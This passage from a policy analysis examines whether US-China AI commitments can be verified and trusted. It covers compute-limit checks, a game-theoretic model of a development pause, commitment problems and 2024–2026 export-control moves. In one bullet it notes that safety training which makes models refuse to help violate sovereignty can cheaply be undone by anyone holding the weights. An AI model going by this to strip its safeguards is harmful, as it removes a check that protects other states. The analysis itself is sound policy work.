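| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help a lot to check the loosest limit but not the strictest, which comes from the draft treaty on superintelligence. Also, as algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs less computing power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and lower limits are harder to check.

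A limit on training also leaves researchers free to search for those better algorithms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. This would give states a clear opening to substitute algorithmic research for the restricted training, although many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to detect.

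A state could also spread one training run across many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that some training methods keep working when a site drops out, so inspectors would have to coordinate their visits.

Checking what known chips are doing could expose models, customers' data and military work unrelated to the agreement. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would measure a data centre's power use or analyse its internal traffic confidentially. Scher suggests having an AI system read a developer's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Like the missile sensor, these tools would reveal one fact and hide the rest. But both governments would have to trust them, and engineers haven't yet built or thoroughly tested many of them.

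Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful about verification because physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But if Coe and Vaynman are right, the extra access could make a government refuse an agreement. Better tools would help by reducing what inspectors need to see.

Even so, a limit on training is easier to check than most limits on military AI. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear weapons, that inspectors can monitor the few large plants that produce nuclear material more easily than the many places where a state could turn it into bombs. If a training limit covers every large run, inspectors also don't have to decide which runs are military. The nuclear case differs on secrecy, because a data centre may hold far more unrelated secrets than a nuclear plant.

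### Limits on autonomous weapons

Inspectors can count drones, but the same drone may wait for an operator or choose its own target, depending on its software. To tell which, they would have to examine the code and then make sure nobody changed it after they left. That code could show an enemy how to fool the drone's sensors. A visit to the factory could also reveal how many drones the country could build in a war, including types the agreement doesn't cover.

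A limit on all armed drones would be easier to check than a limit on autonomous ones, but it would also restrict drones that a person controls. The two countries could instead ban certain uses, such as sending swarms close to each other's warships. Sailors could see a violation once it had begun, without anyone inspecting code. Violations of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement were visible to sailors in a similar way.

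### Whether easy promises need the least checking

It seems natural that promises which are easy to accept need little checking and do little to restrain competition. The five kinds of promise fit this only partly:

| Promise | Can a rival check it now? | What a thorough check exposes | Likely restraint on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Partly, if the incident reaches the rival | Accidents and weak points | Little |
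| Testing before release | Partly, and mostly after release | Models, data and code | Some delay to releases |
| Humans in military decisions | Hardly at all | Command systems and likely targets | Little if narrow, a lot if broad |
| Limits on training compute | Mostly, for very large sites | Models, data and unrelated work | A lot |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Hardly at all, except for visible uses | Sensors, code and production capacity | A lot |

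Incident reporting fits best. Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen promise use almost the same words, but the narrowest needs little checking, while the broadest would be nearly impossible for either country to verify.

The Washington Naval Treaty is a clear exception, because it limited battleship building without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one soon. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared it was. Strict commitments can work without inspectors when cheating is slow and visible. In AI, the construction of huge data centres fits that description better than any military use of software.

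### A pause that gets harder to police

If the United States and China agreed to stop developing more capable models, policing the agreement would get harder every month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, in which both stop capabilities research but continue safety research.

The follower gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. This would be a breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that has promised restraint. The leader's response window is the time it has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. It equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own research. In Gan's main example, the leader restarts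 immediately.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power to do it with. If it started cheating at month 24, it could catch up in 5.74 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

Gan assumes that surviving is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out successfully and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0. If one breaks out successfully, it gets 3.2 and the rival that paused gets 0.6.

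If the leader discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own development and both countries get 1.0. A breakout stops being worthwhile when the chance p of discovery within the response window satisfies

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32%. If inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the amount by which the payoff from a joint pause exceeds the payoff from a race.

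| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The pause is no longer worthwhile once the window falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9. Until then, the agreement can hold, but it can also fail, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

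A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes, but a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 50% would cost 1.56 even at the start, which is more than either country would accept. Leaders who want to be fairly sure of catching a cheat would therefore reject the agreement.

### How safety research could prolong the pause

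Gan then adds a safety commitment. The follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this along with the pause. In the simulation, the commitment reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause by 32%. Applying that cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs lowers it to 6.8% and raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking the pause becomes less tempting and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so the pause can last until month 25.5.

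In this way, a safety commitment can restrain competition that its terms don't cover, because a country that breaks the pause loses the extra safety. In Gan's model of racing companies, by contrast, better safety research leads the companies to speed up.

But safety knowledge doesn't disappear when an agreement ends. If the 32% cut applied to all three catastrophe risks in Gan's formulas, a breakout and a race would become more attractive too. The pause would then need a response window of about 12.6 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start, so it could never begin. If just over a quarter of the cut carried over to a breakout and a race, the commitment would no longer prolong the pause. The result therefore depends heavily on most of the benefit lasting only while the two countries cooperate, for example through joint projects that stop if either cheats.

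Other assumptions also change how long the agreement can last:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
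| The leader would get 55% of strategic control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader's 12-month window also shrinks as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't need to learn from it | It can't start |

With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying after month 31.8, because the pause would end before a breakout could succeed. Gan has no evidence for the values countries place on survival and control, so the direction of these changes is more useful than the dates. If the two countries also stopped adding chips, the catch-up time wouldn't shrink. Tracking new chips could therefore prolong a pause as well as help police it.

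The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the simulation, a leader that restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so the follower's breakout wouldn't be decisive if only that milestone mattered. The model assumes that discoveries are always true and public. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds, in a model of two companies, that restraint is harder to sustain when each can hide its latest progress for a while.

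The most important omission is the danger that monitoring will expose secrets. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but acknowledges that the model leaves out this danger. Suppose the harm from exposure were 0.3 for each country, a fifth of what it gains from pausing instead of racing. Each would then accept monitoring that used at most 1.2 in resources, and the pause could last only until about month 12. If the harm were more than about 0.64, the pause could never start.

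Matched safety research could add to that exposure. Gan suggests that the inspections used to verify the pause could also cover this research at little extra cost, and finds that the research still prolongs the agreement if monitoring costs rise by no more than 27%. But inspectors who check safety research may have to read detailed accounts of how a rival's models fail, and a government might worry much more about that disclosure than about the added expense.

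## Whether either state can believe the other's promise

Even perfect inspections would only show a state what its rival is doing now, not what the rival will do once it is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how this can prevent a deal between two states even when they know each other's aims and would both gain from it. If one of them will later have reason to break the deal, the other refuses it now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

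### Why the follower refuses a fair deal

Suppose a leader and a follower in AI share a benefit worth 100 a year. If they fought over it today, the leader would have a 60% chance of winning, and the fight would permanently destroy a tenth of the benefit. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 54 a year to the leader and 36 to the follower, so both would do better by splitting the benefit 60 to 40.

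Now suppose both expect better AI to raise the leader's chance of winning to 90% next year. The leader could then get 81 a year by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 60, and the follower would get at most 19. Today the follower can either fight and get 36 a year, or accept 40 this year and 19 or less each year after that. Even if the leader gave up the whole 100 in the first year, the follower would have at most 176 after five years, compared with 180 from fighting.

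Inspectors can't solve this problem, because the leader keeps every promise in the first year and hides nothing. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* adds that both states know the stronger one's guarantee "would be worthless once the rising state achieves a dominant position".

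Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, if both countries care enough about the distant future, the follower will fight when it expects the leader's chance of winning to rise by more than about 11 percentage points. But if fighting would destroy half the benefit, no shift in power would make fighting worthwhile.

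*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Powell's condition gives some reason to doubt this for the United States and China, because a nuclear war could destroy far more than half of what they are competing over. A state that is behind and distrusts the leader also has less destructive options than war, such as stealing models, sabotaging data centres or refusing to slow down.

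The leader could also limit its own advantage. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating gains. If the leader shared enough chips or discoveries to keep its chance of winning at 70%, the follower could still get 37 a year and would have no reason to fight.

### Why the leader doubts the follower

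The leader has its own reason to refuse. If it slows down, the follower may catch up and keep going. Sharing chips adds to this risk, because chips are a source of power as well as something to bargain over. Fearon compares such concessions to strategic territory. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

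Powell found that concessions of this kind lead to war only when a single concession causes a large, sudden shift in power. This is another reason to deliver chips in small batches, although a long series of small concessions can still add up to a large one. By the same reasoning, gradual improvement in AI is easier to bargain over than a sudden jump.

### What each government can stake on its word

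Repeated dealings usually make promises more credible. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, so either could quickly confront the other about a promise broken in November. But future meetings may not help if a betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back, however long they expect to be neighbours. Some officials describe losing in AI as similarly final. In April, Bessent said "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over", according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*.

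A law would make an American promise harder to reverse, because a later president would need Congress to repeal it. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI, but Congress has not passed them. The Pentagon can rewrite its existing directive on autonomous weapons by itself. Chinese law offers even less reassurance, since no independent court would enforce it against the Communist Party's leaders.

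China could promise more than the United States about testing companies' AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a registration system through which the Cyberspace Administration of China clears generative AI services and requires security assessments. The American executive order of June 2026 only encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. However, the Chinese regulator's main concerns have been online content and data.

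Public statements can bind a leader if going back on them would be embarrassing. But Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" AI rules, though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and that exception would make it easy for him to back out. It's unclear that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gained from it. Chinese citizens can't vote against Xi if he breaks one.

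### A promise that one administration can reverse

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has almost none of these supports. Without a written text, neither government can quote a sentence that the other has broken. A later president could say that Bessent had described it too broadly, or that it had been Trump's personal view. Each army would then have only its existing reasons to keep humans involved.

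Writing a promise down doesn't protect it from a change of government either. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The official AI talks that began in Geneva in 2024 lapsed when Biden left office. Asia Society says this was mainly because general diplomats and White House officials staffed the talks, rather than institutions with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. The Lima promise on nuclear weapons has lasted better, at least in that neither government seems to have disowned it. It needed no office or budget, and neither army had to change much to keep it.

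Xi has no term limit, so American negotiators have less reason to worry about his successor. But he could still change his mind, because nobody in China can make him keep a promise.

### Chinese reasons for doubt

Tong Zhao, the Carnegie scholar who pointed to the unequal treaties, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The follower in the example would be just as sceptical without that history, because an equal limit would keep the leader ahead and so give it less to fear from withdrawing.

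Zhao (2020) wrote in *View From Beijing* that effective nuclear arms control with China would probably require the United States to take confidence-building measures. The same may be true of AI. Some Chinese observers fear that American requests to share safety data are a trick to obtain Chinese technology, and an American offer to go first would partly ease that suspicion.

American policy gave them a new reason for doubt just before the Shenzhen summit. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. When the partnership behind the declaration began in 2025,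 the State Department said it wasn't meant to isolate any one country.

Chinese state media did not believe this. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. Zhang (2026) wrote in the same newspaper, in *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, that China would not let others control key parts of the supply chain, and that American export controls were helping Chinese chip companies grow. A country that makes its own chips depends less on American promises and has less to lose if it breaks the promises it made in return.

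### American reasons for doubt

Many Americans worry that China will sign an agreement and then ignore it. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but warns that they can turn into binding limits that hurt whichever side honours them. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) stresses that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which also makes a broken promise so dangerous.

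Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks that China expresses concern about AI safety mainly "to make the Americans look bad". There is some evidence for this view. The documents that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published with its v4 model in April 2026 left out safeguards that are common in American laboratories. American officials had also already concluded that China broke its 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets. But Chinese laboratories may do less testing because they have less money and time, or because they think their models aren't yet dangerous enough to need it.

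Even if China kept every promise, that might not persuade the United States to slow down. Many Americans say they would be more comfortable with pacing if their lead were larger, but as Qian pointed out in December 2026, nobody has settled how large it would need to be. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", which doesn't specify when the lead would be large enough to slow down.

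Qian argues that a larger lead might not help, because the anxiety about China isn't really about the lead. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in general capability, yet people keep finding other reasons to think that China is about to win. They cite returning researchers, for example, although 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. They also note that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for computing.

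An American promise to slow down later is hard for China to believe if nobody has said how large a lead is enough, because nobody could then show that the United States had broken its word by continuing to race. A larger lead would reassure the United States, but it would also give China more reason to fear that the United States will exploit it.

The United States could make the promise testable by setting a numerical threshold. For example, it could agree to hold each new frontier model back for three months of extra testing as long as a published index showed China at least six months behind. Chinese officials would then know the rule and could see whether American companies had followed it, though they might still doubt that the next administration would keep it.

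### Who could carry out a promise

A sincere promise can also fail because the people who made it can't carry it out. In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models often lack the authority to decide what happens to those models, and the people with that authority often lack the technical knowledge. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

Trade officials have led the AI talks. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That probably explains why the White House announced a "next" exchange the same month. The incident channel still wasn't operating in mid-November, and VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

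| Promise | Who would carry it out in the United States | Who would carry it out in China | Do the AI negotiators control them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of AI incidents | The White House, the Treasury and cyber agencies | Cyber and security agencies | Partly |
| Testing models before release | Companies, which work with the government voluntarily | Companies and the Cyberspace Administration | No |
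| Keeping humans in military decisions | The Pentagon | The People's Liberation Army | No |
| Easing export controls | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Ministry, though planners can overrule it | Partly |

Bessent leads for the United States, but he has a small staff and no authority over the armed forces. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding. The command may not conflict with the understanding, since it could keep humans involved, but Bessent can't order it to. He has more influence over chips, because the Treasury helped write the November chip rule. But the Commerce Department issues the controls, and The Straits Times reports that Bessent has spoken of differences between the Treasury's views and those of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

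The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the American government's main experts on testing AI. It can evaluate models but can't stop a company from releasing them. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. Chinese negotiators would have little reason to expect an understanding with CAISI to last.

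China has a similar gap. Asia Society points out that China's foreign and commerce ministries can't direct the army, the security services or the economic planners. Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart, oversees finance and trade and has influence among the planners, but the army answers to a separate commission that Xi chairs. China also has no government agency like CAISI. Its AI safety association is a network of research institutes that doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do.

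Only Trump and Xi have authority over both their country's military and its export controls, so a promise from either is backed by more authority than one from a minister. But officers and regulators can act on that promise only if someone turns it into an order.

### How the United States could bind itself

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the hardest version of the commitment problem, which is how the United States could convince other countries in advance that it wouldn't threaten their survival if AI made it powerful enough to do so. Without that assurance, a rival might attack before the United States became that strong.

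Suppose that an aggressive American government valued dominating its rivals at 100. If breaking a public promise would lose it only 10 in reputation, it would break the promise. If it spent 10 in advance to look peaceful, that money would be gone whether or not it later sought dominance, so dominating would still be worth 100 more than holding back. Even a costly signal would therefore be weak evidence of peaceful intent, because an aggressive state that expects total dominance would gain by spending the money and waiting for its chance.

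The United States might decide differently if attacking meant losing a deposit of 120. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit be a large number of American AI chips, kept in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But AI might make the United States so rich that losing the chips would hardly matter, and an aggressive American government might take them back by force.

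Other devices would try to make an attack impossible, or punish it automatically:

- Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo such training, however, and a rival couldn't be sure that the United States had no other models.
- The military could build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. It would have to convert much of its arsenal, and either side might try to fool the sensors. A weapon that simply switches off outside a certain area would be easier to build and check.
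- A switch could cut the power to important military data centres if the United States struck first. A false alarm could then disarm a country that had done nothing wrong.

Congress could act sooner by requiring the president to consult it before any first strike. But a 2014 war powers bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack carried out by AI, which could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers.

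Patell and Guest don't think any single measure would convince a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American aggression. They are more hopeful if the rival is unsure, since several modest measures together might make an attack look too risky. The measures also wouldn't have to last forever if the rival expected to catch up.

Some of these measures could intensify the competition, though. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons might suggest that the United States was close to building such weapons. The measures also limit how the United States would use powerful AI, not how fast it develops the technology, so they would slow the race only if they made China less afraid of losing it.

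### Promises that need no trust

One way to judge a government's promise is to ask whether it would still keep the promise after learning that its rival had broken the same one. If it would, the rival can believe the promise without trusting the government.

Human control over nuclear launch passes this test. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up control of the country's most dangerous arsenal, and that wouldn't become wise for the United States just because China did it. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, two years before Lima, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human involved in launch decisions. A promise to warn the other state about incidents passes when a country's own software has accidentally damaged its rival's infrastructure, because an explanation might prevent retaliation. It doesn't pass when nobody outside the laboratory knows about the accident.

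The Shenzhen promise is believable only in its narrowest version, which covers just the launch of major operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. If one army believed that the other had become faster by removing humans from smaller decisions, it would be strongly tempted to do the same.

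A promise to slow down AI development can easily fail, because a government that discovered its rival was racing would probably start racing again. The promise could hold if inspectors would discover cheating in time and each side kept something the other wanted, such as the next delivery of chips. A promise not to exploit a decisive lead is the hardest to believe, because by the time a country could break it, other countries might be too weak to object.

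## What happened to competition after the commitments of 2024 to 2026

Neither government trusts the other's word very far, so their actions after each promise are better evidence than their statements. The four commitments date from November 2024 and from May, September and November 2026. Official documents show fairly clearly what the two countries did about chips and minerals around those dates. They reveal much less about the armed forces, which publish budgets once a year and keep most of their plans secret.

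### Lima and the last Biden chip rules

Sixteen days after Biden and Xi promised in Lima to keep human control over nuclear weapons, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, took effect on 2 December. Its docket number appears to date from 26 November, and officials can hardly have written such a technical rule in the ten days after Lima. The rule also updated controls from October 2022 that the administration had already revised once, in October 2023, as Bauerle Danzman notes.

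That month, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. These materials are used in chips and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories new procedures for checking their customers. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with 18 countries in the top tier (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). Biden had about a week left in office, which explains the timing better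 than the leaders' statements in Lima do. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule.

The Lima promise covered only nuclear weapons, so nobody had much reason to expect it to change chip policy. There is no sign that it delayed either government.

### A year of restraint without AI talks

The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks in 2025. Their competition over technology both escalated sharply and eased considerably that year.

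China put export controls on seven rare earths in April, after Trump announced his tariffs. On 29 September the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. China widened its rare earth controls in October. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes a direct exchange in which each side suspended its newest controls for a year. The White House said China would also end its retaliation against American chip companies.

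The truce seems to have restrained the Trump administration more than its terms required. According to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the administration refrained from new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyber-espionage because it feared upsetting the truce. The Commerce Department also withdrew a plan to restrict imports of Chinese drones. But Congress wrote limits on outbound investment into law, and the communications regulator restricted drones from all foreign countries.

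This is fairly good evidence that an agreement in one area can restrain competition in another, because it shows which measures officials had reason to take and why they held back. But the agreement was a trade deal, made while AI talks were frozen.

Selling chips to China also became easier during the truce. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than China could previously buy, in return for 25% of the revenue. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China to half the amount sold for use in the United States. Another requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. These changes came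 at least four months before the leaders agreed on an AI dialogue in Beijing, so that agreement can't have caused them.

China then bought few H200s. In November 2026 Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Scholars at Fudan University instead blamed the licence conditions, which required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and so raised Chinese fears of tampering or backdoors. Trump explained Chinese self-sufficiency by saying, according to KJZZ, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." None of these explanations involves a safety commitment.

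### New talks, but no brakes

The Beijing summit of May 2026 restarted the AI talks but changed little else. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, wrote on 3 June that neither side had announced new export controls or tariffs, and that both had prioritized the truce. This restraint had begun six months before the summit.

Trump also did not become more willing to regulate American AI. On 21 May, six days after the summit ended, he called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he worried the order would get in the way of the American lead over China, so the new dialogue does not seem to have reassured him. He later accepted a looser, voluntary framework.

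Before Xi's visit in September, members of Trump's team still disagreed about whether to negotiate on AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Trump's AI adviser David Sacks told Fox News that the United States did not trust China and could not check its conduct. Bessent told Congress that the government was "solving for both innovation and safety", but he also defended limits on chip exports, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026).

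On 26 September the two governments published their agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

He was answering Americans who wanted to slow AI down, and he was not renouncing the incident channel. A country can report accidents without slowing its AI development. But his remarks are evidence against the idea that the agreement had made him more willing to slow down. They also raise doubts about the planned exchange of testing methods, which would require some of the openness he was rejecting.

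### Three weeks in November

The weeks around the Shenzhen summit contained almost every kind of move at once:

- On 5 November the United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).
- On 9 November China extended its pause on rare earth controls to the same date, as Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported.
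- On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains.
- On 16 November the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.
- On 24 November China extended its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban to 27 January.
- On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity.

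The chip rule seriously tightened export controls. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI exports. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's threshold for rented computing power at the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government saw a high risk of smuggling.

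Officials will review applications case by case, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so it isn't a complete ban. But it reverses the bureau's earlier advice, described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that renting out computing power fell outside its controls.

Both countries nevertheless kept the written bargain over rare earths and the Affiliates Rule. The United States tightened a restriction the bargain didn't mention, which looks like a substitute for the measures it did cover. China threatened countermeasures, but eight days later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the extension roughly matched the expiry of the tariff deal, and that China still banned exports for American military use. China held back after the Shenzhen summit, but the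 trade talks explain this better than the understanding on military AI does.

The San Francisco Declaration required less of its signatories than the chip rule required of companies. The State Department's announcement, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and AI security. Pax Silica, the American-led partnership behind the declaration, has grown to 26 signatories, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started with 29 members in July and now has 37. The two groups are plainly rivals, but some countries work with both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia agreed to hold its own dialogue with China on AI safety and governance within days of signing the declaration.

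### What the armed forces did

Military spending shows little sign of restraint. In June 2025 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them a separate budget line. Its request for 2027, published in April 2026, included about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare. The two figures may not cover the same programmes, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in both 2024 and 2025 and by 7% in 2026, though the budget doesn't show how much went to AI.

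Both governments drew up these budgets before the Beijing summit, so the budgets can't show the effects of the 2026 promises. They can only show that spending kept growing after the Lima promise, which didn't require either country to limit its spending.

In June 2026, weeks after the summit, Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies in a memorandum to adopt AI faster. The White House says the memorandum also requires systems in the field to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserves clear lines of accountability. Plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring American drone programmes together followed in early October, about a week after the September summit.

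China's armed forces were moving in the same direction. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that war was becoming "intelligentised", and the army displayed uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. China can pursue the faster decisions that Kitsch Liao described to VOA and still keep the narrowest version of the Shenzhen promise.

### Geneva, two days after Shenzhen

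Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval, were an early test of the Shenzhen understanding because they covered a closely related subject and ended two days after the leaders met. The talks were among the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva* (Moise, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the chairman proposed two years of negotiations towards binding rules, while the United States proposed five years towards nonbinding ones.

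In a working paper described in Actualno's *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре* (2026), American officials argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, that governments can update nonbinding rules faster than binding ones, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. The first argument is a reasonable objection to a new treaty, but it was no reason to refuse a rule like the one Trump had just accepted in conversation with Xi.

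On 21 November the members agreed to work on an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding commitments.

American opposition to UN resolutions on autonomous weapons had hardened since Lima, but most of the change came before the 2026 promises. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) records that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against such a resolution in December 2024. The United States voted against a similar one in late 2025. It voted no again in October 2026, a month after agreeing to the AI incident channel, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

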